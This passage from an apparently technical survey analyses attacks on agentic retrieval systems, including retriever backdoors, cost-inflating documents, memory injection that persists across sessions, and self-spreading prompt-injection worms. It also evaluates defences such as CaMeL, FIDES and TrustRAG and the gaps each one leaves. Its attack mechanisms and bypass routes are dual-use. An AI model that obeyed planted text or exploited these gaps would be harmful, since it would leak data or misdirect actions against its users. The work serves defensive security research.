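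Xu and colleagues didn't test naive RAG with the same retrievers, so the agent may still have outperformed a single search. But their results limit how far the explanation for Korn's results applies. Additional searches help when they bring in independent evidence, and a second query to a compromised retriever may not do that. An agent with a separate keyword search or web access would have a better chance of detecting that something is wrong.

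As with other attacks on the retriever, the attacker has to get the company to install it. This attacker also has to know enough about the company's documents to train it.

### Longer searches and higher costs

Naive RAG does roughly the same amount of work for every question. An agent keeps searching until it decides it has enough evidence, so an attacker who can delay that decision can make the agent slower and more expensive to run.

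Xu and colleagues trained a retriever to make agents search for longer when a question contained a trigger. For those questions, it favoured passages like the ones that had led agents to keep searching in earlier runs. At the strongest setting, the average number of searches rose by 78% to 88% and the amount of text in the final context by 81% to 87%. Answers took 80% to 126% longer, and their F1 score fell by 24 to 29 points. No search reached the limit of 100 rounds.

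An attacker may be able to get a similar effect by changing only a document's tone. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) rewrote one of five retrieved documents to sound hesitant, as though its facts needed more checking, without changing those facts or giving the agent instructions. GPT-4.1 agents then used 104% to 194% more tokens, while their accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. Token use rose most in an agent that reviews its own work, possibly because the hesitant tone made it doubt each answer.

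The document contains no false claim and no command, so this is neither knowledge poisoning nor prompt injection as usually defined. The evidence is weak. The preprint has an unfinished appendix, and no table supports the abstract's claim of up to 4.4 times as many reasoning steps. Zhou and Wang also placed the altered document directly among the retrieved results, so they didn't test whether a search would find it.

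If an attack makes a fraction f of questions cost a proportion g more than usual, the total bill rises by f × g. For example, if one question in ten contains the trigger and each of those costs 85% more, the bill rises by 8.5%, which is less serious than a stolen contract. Limiting the number of searches also caps the cost, but it can stop the agent before it finds the answer.

These attacks still matter for the claim of strictly greater exposure. In the illustrative count, a search-only agent had the same six paths as naive RAG. If higher running costs count as a harmful effect, it gains two more, one from the corpus and one from the retriever. Neither path exists in naive RAG, whose cost is nearly fixed, or in a tool-using agent without a corpus. The full combination then has eight new paths instead of six.

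### The break-even point

The lower success rate in Korn's experiment reduces expected harm only if each success does about as much damage as before. Let c₁ be the damage from one successful attack on naive RAG and c₂ the damage from one on the agent. With the same number of attempts, the agent suffers more expected harm from the optimised document if

0.438 × c₂ > 0.819 × c₁,

or c₂ / c₁ > 0.819 / 0.438 ≈ 1.9.

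This is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular company. The rates come from one model and one set of questions, and the uncertainty that Korn reports for them already allows a ratio between about 1.7 and 2.1. Other comparisons give different results:

| Comparison | Fixed search | Agent | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korn, optimised document | 81.9% | 43.8% | 1.9 |
| Korn, plain document when retrieved | 49.3% | 14.9% | 3.3 |
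| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling | 90.5% | 77.8% | 1.2 |
| Dong and colleagues, average of 17 models with tool calling | 63.1% | 49.3% | 1.3 |

For a search-only agent, a false answer probably does about as much damage as in naive RAG. An employee who reads the false claim that the canteen closes at two o'clock misses lunch with either system. The ratio of damage between the two systems is then close to 1, and at Korn's rates the agent reduces the expected harm from the optimised document by about 47%.

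An agent that acts on what it finds can easily pass the break-even point. Suppose employees notice half of all false answers from naive RAG before acting on them. If an agent acts at once and nobody checks, each successful attack does twice as much damage on average. That ratio of 2 is slightly above the break-even point, even though each mistake that is acted on does the same harm in both systems.

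Some mistakes also do more harm when an agent makes them. A false answer about a supplier's bank details may mislead one employee, who might telephone the supplier before paying. An agent that updates the payment records could send the payment for every later invoice to the wrong account. If that did ten times the damage, the expected harm from the agent would be more than five times that from naive RAG, even though attacks on the agent succeed less often.

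The calculation also assumes that attackers don't change their methods. Korn's attacker used a document designed for naive RAG, and the results from *KidnapRAG* suggest that an attacker who plans for an agent can do better. The two studies used different models, questions and goals, so a rate from one shouldn't be used in the other's formula. But if a new attack raised the agent's rate to naive RAG's 81.9%, the break-even ratio would fall to 1, and any additional damage from the agent's actions would make the agent the worse choice.

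The ratio covers only the path from a false document to a false belief. If the agent can also send mail, the same document store opens other paths to harm, which add to the total expected harm. A company can avoid those paths and keep the benefit of repeated searching by letting the agent search any number of times but having an employee send the mail.

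## Memory that agents write and later retrieve

Most of the attacks described so far last only as long as the hostile text stays in a source that the agent reads. An agent with persistent memory can copy that text into its own notes, where it may keep affecting the agent after the original email or web page is gone.

### From one session to the next

Suppose the company assistant keeps notes, and someone posing as a supplier emails an employee:

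1. The email gives a new address for purchase orders, and the assistant reads it while summarising the day's mail.
2. At the end of the session, the assistant saves a note that the supplier's address has changed.
3. Two weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to send the supplier an order. The assistant searches its notes for the supplier's name and finds the new address.
4. It sends the order, with the agreed prices, to the attacker.

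By then the employee may have deleted the email. If the note doesn't record where the address came from, the assistant can't tell it apart from one the employee gave.

Let Lⱼ be the contents of the memory after session j, xⱼ the user's request, and Cⱼ everything the agent reads and writes during the session. With R as the retriever and U as the procedure that updates the memory, the cycle is:

retrieved notes = R(xⱼ, Lⱼ₋₁), then Lⱼ = U(Lⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ)

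Cⱼ can include a stranger's text, and U can carry it into every later session.

In naive RAG with a read-only corpus, a planted document can affect many answers, but answering a question never adds anything to the corpus. A tool-using agent without memory discards its context when the session ends. It can read a hostile email again only if a later task takes it back to the mailbox, and deleting the email ends the attack. If the agent has memory and saves a false address from the email, that address can affect a later task that never touches the mailbox.

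*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sorts known attacks by whether their persistence depends on retrieval. EchoLeak's did, because the hostile email sat in the mailbox and was retrieved only when a question matched it. Some agents instead load part of their memory at the start of every session, so an attacker's text stored there doesn't have to match a question.

### Ways into the memory

In AgentPoison, the attacker wrote directly to the agent's store. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has only an ordinary user account. The attack, MINJA, also targets agents that reuse solved tasks as examples, but these agents draw them from a memory shared by all users. The attacker's questions lead the agent to save records containing a false reasoning step, such as that patient A's data is now under patient B. When a doctor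 later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records, repeats the false step and looks up the wrong patient.

The tests covered a shopping agent, a hospital-records agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each target, the attacker sent 10 or 15 queries, mixed at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries and repeated it for 76.8% of later queries about the target. The repeat rate ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

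Harmless records sometimes weakened the attack. When the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, the success rate on that hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but for the shopping agent it fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. Dong, Xu and colleagues suggest that questions in the hospital database are so alike across patients that the retriever often returns genuine records instead of the false ones. The attack also needs a shared memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker first has to take over the victim's account.

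An attacker without an account can publish a web page and wait for an agent to read it. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. The first was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent text. Ordinary injections dropped out of the window as new text arrived. The paper's injection made the agent keep returning to the attacker's page, and each visit put a fresh copy of the injection in the window. It was still there after 20 unrelated tasks.

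The second memory was a searchable database of 3,000 entries. Before the 20 unrelated tasks, the agent went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the hostile page. It saved about 240 copies of the text, less than a tenth of the database, but when the retriever returned 50 entries, about 23 of them were hostile. The paper also describes agents infected by a single page, but only as case studies without success rates.

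Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that any memory system that removes duplicates would defeat an attack that relies on hundreds of copies. They used one hostile email or calendar invitation per attack. They tested an office assistant with five memory systems, ran each with four models, and filled the memory with a simulated working week. In the main tests, the message contained a false claim or a polite request, such as a notice that a colleague's email address had changed.

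Across 16 scenarios, the agents saved the attacker's text about 98% of the time. When the user then made a request that the attacker had anticipated, the saved text altered the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases. Torres and colleagues describe the 60% figure as the rate after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be lower.

Polite wording also made the text harder to recognise. A model asked to look for prompt injections flagged 85% of the versions written as commands but only 6% of the polite ones. A false address in an email is closer to knowledge poisoning than to prompt injection, and here the agent itself adds it to the store.

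### Five memory systems compared

Memory systems differ in what they save and how they search it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these differences matter by running the same kinds of attack against five systems. It joins tasks from AgentDojo into sequences, with a new session for each task. The agent searches its memory before each task and updates it afterwards. The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result, normally in the first session.

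The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one area of work, such as banking, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. The last column is for texts that another model revised to suit each memory system, and the other figures are for unrevised texts.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Text saved | Later tasks that retrieve it | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, revised text |
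|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | Several layers, with a core that stays in context | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent follows what it retrieves. For A-MEM, this is 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 0.21. Graphiti saved the hostile text almost every time, but its searches return relations between entities rather than the full record, so the agent never retrieved the text in most later tasks. Counting the hostile texts in memory would therefore overstate the danger for Graphiti.

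Revising the text had different effects in each system. In Letta, it raised the retrieval rate only from 65% to 72%, but raised the rate at which the agent followed the retrieved text from 24% to 64%. In Mem0, the revised text was also more likely to survive fact extraction. The ranking of the systems therefore depends partly on the attacker's effort. With three other models, A-MEM and Memora were again consistently among the more vulnerable systems, and Graphiti was the least vulnerable.

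Mem0's low saving rate suggests that rewriting a session before saving it removes some hostile text. *Zombie Agents* also supports this, since its attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its raw history, about 12% when it saved written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. But in the tests by Torres and colleagues, nearly all the hostile messages survived rewriting. Rewriting may discard a long set of instructions as noise but keep a short claim about a new email address, which looks like a fact worth saving.

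Torres and colleagues also tested ExpeL, which saves past attempts at tasks and treats them as examples instead of facts. It was the least vulnerable of their five systems to saved text, with rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. But it followed an ordinary prompt injection from AgentDojo 92% of the time, while three of the other systems almost never did.

The 60% in that study and the 8% to 21% in *MemoryDojo* measure different things. Torres and colleagues tested each attack only on the request it was designed for, while Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the planted text. The first figure is more useful for assessing the risk from an attacker with a specific goal, such as diverting the next order to a supplier. The second gives a better idea of how often a general instruction would interfere with an agent's work.

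### How long the effect lasts

AgentDojo and similar benchmarks check for harm in the session where the agent reads the hostile text. With A-MEM and a revised text, this check would have caught the attack 19% of the time, but the text affected 44% of later tasks. The 93 sequences had 802 sessions in total, which leaves about 7.6 later tasks per sequence. One planted text therefore led to an average of 0.44 × 7.6 ≈ 3.3 harmful later tasks.

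These failures can be concentrated in a few sequences. With Letta, unrevised texts affected 15% of later tasks, and those tasks fell in only 17% of sequences, which suggests that once a text interfered with one task, it kept interfering with later ones. With A-MEM, the failures were spread over 46% of sequences.

An agent that acts on a hostile note may save an account of what it did, which creates another copy of the hostile text, so deleting the first note may not end the attack. Among later tasks that retrieved hostile text, 18% to 40% received at least one of these new copies when the text was unrevised, and 37% to 63% did when it was revised. The experiment excluded retrieved notes from what the agent saved, so the agent wasn't simply saving its old notes again.

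In another set of sequences, which mixed different kinds of work and ran for up to 60 sessions, the attack's effect faded over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the attack still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, which is consistent with Letta's design, which supplies the same core text in every session.

All of these sequences began with an empty memory. The researchers then repeated the mixed sequences after giving the agent a history of harmless conversations, averaging 48 sessions. Letta retrieved the hostile text in 8% of tasks, down from 56%, and none of its later tasks showed the harmful behaviour. Memora's rate fell to 5.3% of tasks, but the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

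A full memory seems to protect against planted text in the same way as a corpus with many genuine documents on the subject, by giving the planted text more competition. It may also affect which new information the agent rates as important enough to keep. A newly installed assistant is probably at the greatest risk, especially if it reads an old mailbox on its first day.

These are all controlled experiments with simulated users and data, and they measure time in sessions rather than days. They don't show how often attackers try this in practice. *The Promptware Kill Chain* also lists a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT called Zombie Agent, unrelated to the research paper with a similar name. An email or file gave the attacker persistence that didn't depend on retrieval, along with a way to extract data. This is evidence about a deployed product, but not of a real victim. *MemoryDojo* cites a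 February 2026 Microsoft report on the manipulation of AI memory for profit, so some real attempts may already be happening.

### From one assistant to another

If an agent can copy hostile text into its own memory, it may also be able to send that text to another agent. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) demonstrated this with email assistants, in an attack known as Morris II. Each assistant stores the emails it receives and retrieves relevant ones when it writes a new message:

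1. A hostile email arrives, and the assistant stores it.
2. The user later needs to answer someone else, and the assistant retrieves the hostile email as context.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and reproduces them in the reply, together with private details from other emails.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle begins again there.

Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, explains in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) that the reply infects the new client when its assistant stores it; nobody has to click on anything.

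The experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, according to Matsuoka. About one in five of the emails that the model generated compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the infection grows if each infected assistant writes to more than about five people who use the same kind of assistant. This threshold is only a rough guide, because many recipients would have a different assistant or none, and the models of 2024 are long out of date.

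Matsuoka gives a more general example with two kinds of agent. Within each kind, an infected agent passes the text to fewer than one other agent on average, so the infection would die out if the two kinds never communicated. Messages between them raise the overall growth factor to 1.092 per generation, so the infection keeps spreading. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting what they can save reduce the factor to 0.381. Matsuoka made up the rates, but the example shows that testing each kind of agent separately could miss a worm.

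The Morris II paper also presents a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares the model's input with its output, since text that copies itself has to appear in both. The paper reports high accuracy and a low false-positive rate, even though ordinary replies often quote the message they answer. Matsuoka describes the work as a demonstration that such a worm is feasible, not an observation of one spreading outside a laboratory.

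*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) targets OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations, rather than purpose-built email assistants. The attack makes an agent change its own configuration file, which the software loads at the start of every session. The agent then acts on the attacker's text after every restart and passes it to other agents in shared chat channels. In Morris II, by contrast, the text has an effect only when an assistant retrieves it.

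The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of those that used a malicious add-on from the platform's marketplace. It spread through as many as five agents in succession, though the text became less effective as models reworded it. All the tests ran on isolated private networks. OpenClaw's own sandbox could block the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

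*AgentWorm* is weaker evidence than Morris II about the combination of retrieval and tools, because an agent that can edit its own configuration doesn't need a retriever or a corpus to keep hostile instructions between sessions. The attack shows what tools and lasting storage can do together, and a tool-using agent can have both without RAG.

### Naive RAG that saves its own answers

Retrieval can produce a similar cycle without an agent. Suppose a company has a naive RAG system, and a script saves each answer in the document store to help with later questions. A planted page falsely says the canteen closes at two o'clock. An employee asks when it closes, the system repeats the false time, and the script saves the answer.

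Someone then corrects the page. The next time an employee asks, the retriever may return both the corrected page and the saved answer, and if the model relies on the saved answer, the script saves another copy. Once there are five copies, they could fill all five places in the search results, as the planted texts often did in the PoisonedRAG experiments. The designer fixed every step in advance, so the model never chose what to search for or save.

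The question-answering agent in the MINJA experiments comes close to this design. It had no tools, retrieved five similar questions from its memory, and saved every answer. The false reasoning appeared for 68.9% of later questions about the target. The first version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* likewise defines the vulnerable systems as RAG applications that continuously add the data they receive to their database. Such applications don't need an agent to control the search.

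An attack can have a lasting effect when the system saves text where it will later retrieve it. If a naive RAG system can save its answers this way, a planted page can lead to a wrong answer weeks later even without an agent. Comparing a read-only RAG system with an agent that keeps notes would wrongly attribute this risk to the agent.

An agent still adds routes into and out of the memory. The naive system saves only answers about its documents, while the company assistant can save something from an email, a web page or a customer's ticket. It can later act on that note by sending mail or changing a record. In the illustrative count, these routes fall under existing pairs, such as "tool output to unauthorised action", so memory adds no new cell to the table. But the person harmed may be someone who never saw the hostile text. In a shared memory, a note saved from one employee's email could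 redirect an order that a colleague places a month later.

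## Whether defences for each part protect the combination

A company that connects document search to a mail and ticket agent could protect the search with defences from the RAG literature and the agent with defences against prompt injection. Researchers designed each set of defences for attacks on one part, but most of the new attack paths run from one part to the other.

### Defences for retrieval

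The earliest defences control what enters the corpus. The company could check a supplier's new manuals before the nightly job copies them in, or limit who can upload files. Tran and colleagues also describe RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in its retrieval score, and tools that strip hidden prompts out of web pages. Controlling sources can also help after an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that if only employees can write to a knowledge base, the company can probably find out who planted a text. But controlling sources does little against a supplier whose own manual is the official source.

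Other defences compare the retrieved passages. GRADA, a reranker, builds a graph of their similarities and uses it to rank suspicious ones lower. Some filters flag unusual wording or passages with an abnormally large influence on the answer. RobustRAG generates a separate answer from each passage and then combines them, which limits how much one false passage can affect the final answer.

Agreement among passages protects the answer only when most of the passages are genuine, and it does not protect a fact that appears on only one page.

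After the damage is done, traceback tools identify which documents led to a bad answer. They help a company clean its corpus, but Tran and colleagues describe them as largely diagnostic.

### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

A defence can also cause wrong answers. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared four answers to each question, from a clean and a poisoned corpus, with and without a defence. If P is the number of attacks that the defence prevents and J is the number of successes that it introduces, the net reduction is

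N = P − J.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B answered 100 HotpotQA questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, using five retrieved passages per question. With one planted text per question, 60 answers contained the attacker's false claim. The experiment then added a version of TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between the remaining passages and what the model already knows. This defence removed the false claim from 20 answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60.

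This count makes TrustRAG look worse than it was. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed pairs of answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where TrustRAG had seemed to prevent the false claim, but only six of the 20 where it had seemed to introduce it. In the other 14, the answer mentioned the claim but questioned or rejected it. A language model judged whether each of the 100 answers endorsed the claim, and found 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it, with about ten uncertain cases in each condition. TrustRAG therefore helped overall, but six answers endorsed the false claim only when the defence was on.

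An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence did harm, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that stop the system from answering when they find unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. They set each one to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, two of the detectors caught 59 of the 60 bad answers when each question had one planted text, but none of the 96 when each had five. A single planted text can stand out from the four genuine ones retrieved with it, but a full set of five may look as consistent as clean results.

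The study tests only naive RAG, using adapted versions of the published defences and fairly old models. It is also unclear how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy on ordinary questions, because the judging model could not classify 147 of 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions as correct or incorrect.

### Defences for tool-using agents

One common defence is to mark all outside text as untrusted, by enclosing or labelling it, and to instruct or train the model to treat it as data. Another is to use an injection detector, often a second language model, to scan incoming text or the agent's output for signs of an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker then has to deceive both models, which is harder but not impossible.

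These defences can look stronger in published tests than they are if the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the published defences it tested.

Tool permissions work even if nobody recognises the attack. For example, an agent can choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the software can switch off the rest. If an employee asks for a summary of the day's tickets, the mail tool stays off. But if the employee asks for a reply to a customer's email, the mail tool has to be on, and a hostile email could make the agent misuse it.

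Human approval covers some of these cases, but an employee can judge only what they can see and understand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a reply that carries stolen data in non-printing characters, so it would look normal to someone checking it. They also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, as most developers did in the Anthropic study described earlier.

### Two documents and two filters

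Suppose the company runs a truth check and an injection detector on every retrieved page. A contractor plants a page that lists the wrong oil for a machine but contains no command. A supplier uploads a manual that gets every statement about the machine right but includes a request for the assistant to close all open complaints.

| Document | Truth check | Injection detector |
|---|---|---|
| The page with the wrong oil | Can catch it | Lets it through |
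| The correct manual with a command | Lets it through | Can catch it |

Running both checks covers both documents, but it gives less protection than two layers of defence usually would, because only one of the checks can stop each document. Suppose the truth check misses 10% of false claims and the detector misses 10% of commands. Then 10% of each kind of attack gets through. If each check worked equally well on both kinds, and their mistakes were independent, only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% would get past both.

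An attack on agentic RAG can also start in one part and do damage in another. The planted page that sends repair tickets to the caterers contains no command, so the injection detector lets it through. The security of the ticket system then depends on the truth check, which the ticket agent's developers may never have needed before.

### Designs that limit what text can cause

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will get past every filter and restrict what they can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that after an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six design patterns:

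- **Action selector:** the model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model chooses all its tool calls before it reads any outside text.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns something restricted, such as yes or no, so that a hostile document can affect only its own result.
- **Dual LLM:** a privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.
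- **Code then execute:** the model writes a program for the task in advance, and the program can call tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation:** the software removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose, so a hostile prompt can't influence the final wording.

One of their case studies is a retrieval system that screens job applications. If the software only returns the résumés that best match a query, no model reads them, so an instruction hidden in one has no effect. If a model then summarises the best matches, the hidden instruction can take effect. An applicant can also tailor a résumé to the public job advertisement so that it ranks high enough to be included. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure agents built for a specific application but could not yet secure general-purpose agents in 2025.

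### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao proposed an early version of this separation in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024). A planning model receives only trusted information, a separate executor handles everything else, and a security monitor stops untrusted results from returning to the planner. If the agent merges a trusted file with an untrusted one, the monitor also keeps the merged file from the planner.

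CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to find a supplier's address in its manual and email an order there:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a program that searches for the manual, extracts an address and sends the order to it.
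2. The software runs the search and retrieves the manual, which contains a planted instruction to send out the company's contracts.
3. A quarantined model reads the manual and returns an address. It can't call tools, and the planning model never sees the manual.
4. The software keeps tags on each value that record where it came from and who may read it. Before it sends the order, it checks the tags against the company's security policy.

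The planted instruction can't make the assistant send the contracts, because the program has no step that sends them. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the supplier's. The policy check then has to stop the order from going to that address, perhaps by requiring the employee to confirm any address that came from a document.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same limit for dual-LLM agents in general. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Tags stop this leak because they mark the reply as containing private data.

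Tags on data don't stop every leak, however. Suppose a program files a ticket in one public queue if the quarantined model answers "yes" and in another if it answers "no". A hostile document could make the model answer "yes" only when a private note contains a particular fact. The ticket contains none of the note's text, but anyone who sees which queue it is in learns one bit about the note.

CaMeL completed somewhat fewer user tasks on AgentDojo than an undefended agent. But it enforces its policies in ordinary software, so they hold even if the quarantined model follows an injected instruction.

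### FIDES and the cost of policy checks

FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, gives more detailed evidence on this trade-off. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both use the dual-LLM pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it.

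The labels combine when the agent combines data. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Eve may read one document, and Bob, Eve and a contractor may read another, only Bob and Eve may read a summary of both:

{Alice, Bob, Eve} ∩ {Bob, Eve, contractor} = {Bob, Eve}

FIDES enforces two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable that the planner can pass to other tools without reading it.

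Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 genuine successful attacks against a basic agent and 20 against one that chose its tools in advance. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent, so the checks provided the security. Separating planning from reading mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks.

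The table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed about 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worse on travel, partly because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models would probably do better.

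Better models can't recover every lost task, because the policy blocks some of them by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy doesn't allow. The company assistant would have the same problem with the onboarding checklist.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew where the attacks would appear. A company has to label its data without knowing this, and if it wrongly trusts a supplier's manual, the checks won't block an attacker's instruction inside it. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't address the poisoned descriptions tested in *MCPTox*.

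### Fixed plans and iterative search

These designs conflict with the main advantage of agentic RAG, which is that the agent decides what to search for next based on what it has just read. An attacker who wrote a retrieved page can therefore influence that decision.

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can choose its actions. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the available data are d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

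⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

"Send my three latest emails to Bob" is data-independent because the same two steps work whatever the emails contain. The steps for "Find out why this machine keeps stopping" usually depend on what the agent reads. The first manual might refer to a fault log, the log might point to a faulty sensor, and the agent might then need the sensor's service record. A planner that hasn't read the manual doesn't know that the agent will need the log or the service record.

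Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same drawback for an agent that answers questions from a database. If no model reads the query results, instructions planted in the database can't influence the agent, but the agent also can't check whether the results are enough to answer the question and search again if they aren't.

There are several compromises:

**Leaving gaps in the plan.** Suppose an employee asks for the phone number of a manual's author. The planner can schedule a search for the manual, have a quarantined model extract the author's name, and use that name in a second search. A hostile manual could supply an invented name that matches only the attacker's documents, much as in *KidnapRAG*, but it couldn't make the agent run a third search or send an email. The planner can fix the steps in advance only if the employee's question reveals which ones the agent will need.

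**Limiting the answers that the planner sees.** In FIDES, the planner can ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question or give it a list of options. The planner could prepare four follow-up searches and let the quarantined model choose one. As with an agent's choice of links, each choice from four options carries at most two bits, so an attacker can pass at most ten bits to the planner in five choices. That is enough to misdirect the search but far too little to deliver a written instruction. But the agent can't search for anything that isn't on the list.

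IPIGuard, by An and colleagues, plans tool calls in advance but lets the agent add calls that only read information. This suits agentic RAG well, since the agent can follow up on what it finds without gaining new ways to change anything. An and colleagues regard read-only calls as safe, which is reasonable for searches of an internal document store but not for every read-only tool, because a request for a web page can carry private data to an attacker's server.

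**Separating research from action.** The company could let one agent search the document store without restriction, but give it no web access and no tools that take actions. This agent would return its findings to the employee, who could then ask a second agent to send an email or update a ticket. The second agent would need to treat any text copied from the findings as untrusted. This design keeps iterative search but loses some automation, because the employee has to connect the two steps.

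A strict fixed plan could make the assistant more vulnerable to false claims. In Korn's experiment, the agent resisted poisoning better than naive RAG did, and extra searches are a likely reason. A plan that blocks those searches to stop prompt injection may remove some of that resistance. The studies of CaMeL, FIDES and IPIGuard don't measure this effect because they use AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can misdirect an agent's actions, not whether false documents mislead it.

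### Why controlling actions does not stop a false answer

If a planted page names the wrong oil, the assistant can search the store, read the page and report the wrong oil without taking any unauthorised action, so a policy that checks tool calls has nothing to block. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES doesn't check them by default. Their count of genuine attacks also excludes those that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data.

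Checking the labels on replies would help only a little. An integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced an answer, not whether the answer is true. The company could refuse to display answers based on untrusted documents, but then the assistant couldn't use suppliers' manuals. A mistake in a trusted employee's document would still get through.

False text can also reach other people through an action that the employee did authorise. FIDES can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message. This is sensible when an employee wants to send a colleague a summary of web pages, but a hostile page could still make the summary false or insert an instruction for the colleague's assistant. That assistant would then receive the attack from a trusted colleague, even though the first assistant had followed its policy.

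Controlling actions can still prevent some kinds of damage from false claims. If the policy requires bank details to come from a trusted supplier record, the agent can't on its own pay a different account listed on a planted page, though the page can still mislead an employee who reads it.

### The company assistant with defences

The table applies these defences to the full version of the company assistant, which can access documents, mail, the web, tickets and saved notes.

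| Attack path | Defence that covers it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| False page in the store → wrong answer | Source control, comparison of passages, repeated search | Facts that appear on only one page, or several planted pages that agree |
| Instruction in a manual → closed ticket | Choosing actions before reading, or blocking actions that untrusted text led to | Tasks in which the employee wants the agent to follow a document |
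| False queue name in a page → misdirected ticket | Requiring the queue name to come from a trusted list | Mistakes in the list itself |
| Hostile email → contracts sent to an outsider | Checking who may read the data before sending it | Small leaks through the agent's choice of action |
| Hostile page → private data in a web or image request | Blocking external images and restricting web addresses | Approved services that pass data on, and secrets short enough to leak through a few requests |
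| Planted page → misdirected searches | A limit on searches, with prepared follow-up queries | Wrong or incomplete answers |
| Hostile email → saved note → order sent to the wrong address | Keeping the source label with the note and confirming new addresses | Labels lost when the agent rewrites its notes, or careless approval |
| Hostile tool description → unauthorised action | Reviewing descriptions and fixing the approved version | A trusted supplier that turns hostile or gets hacked |
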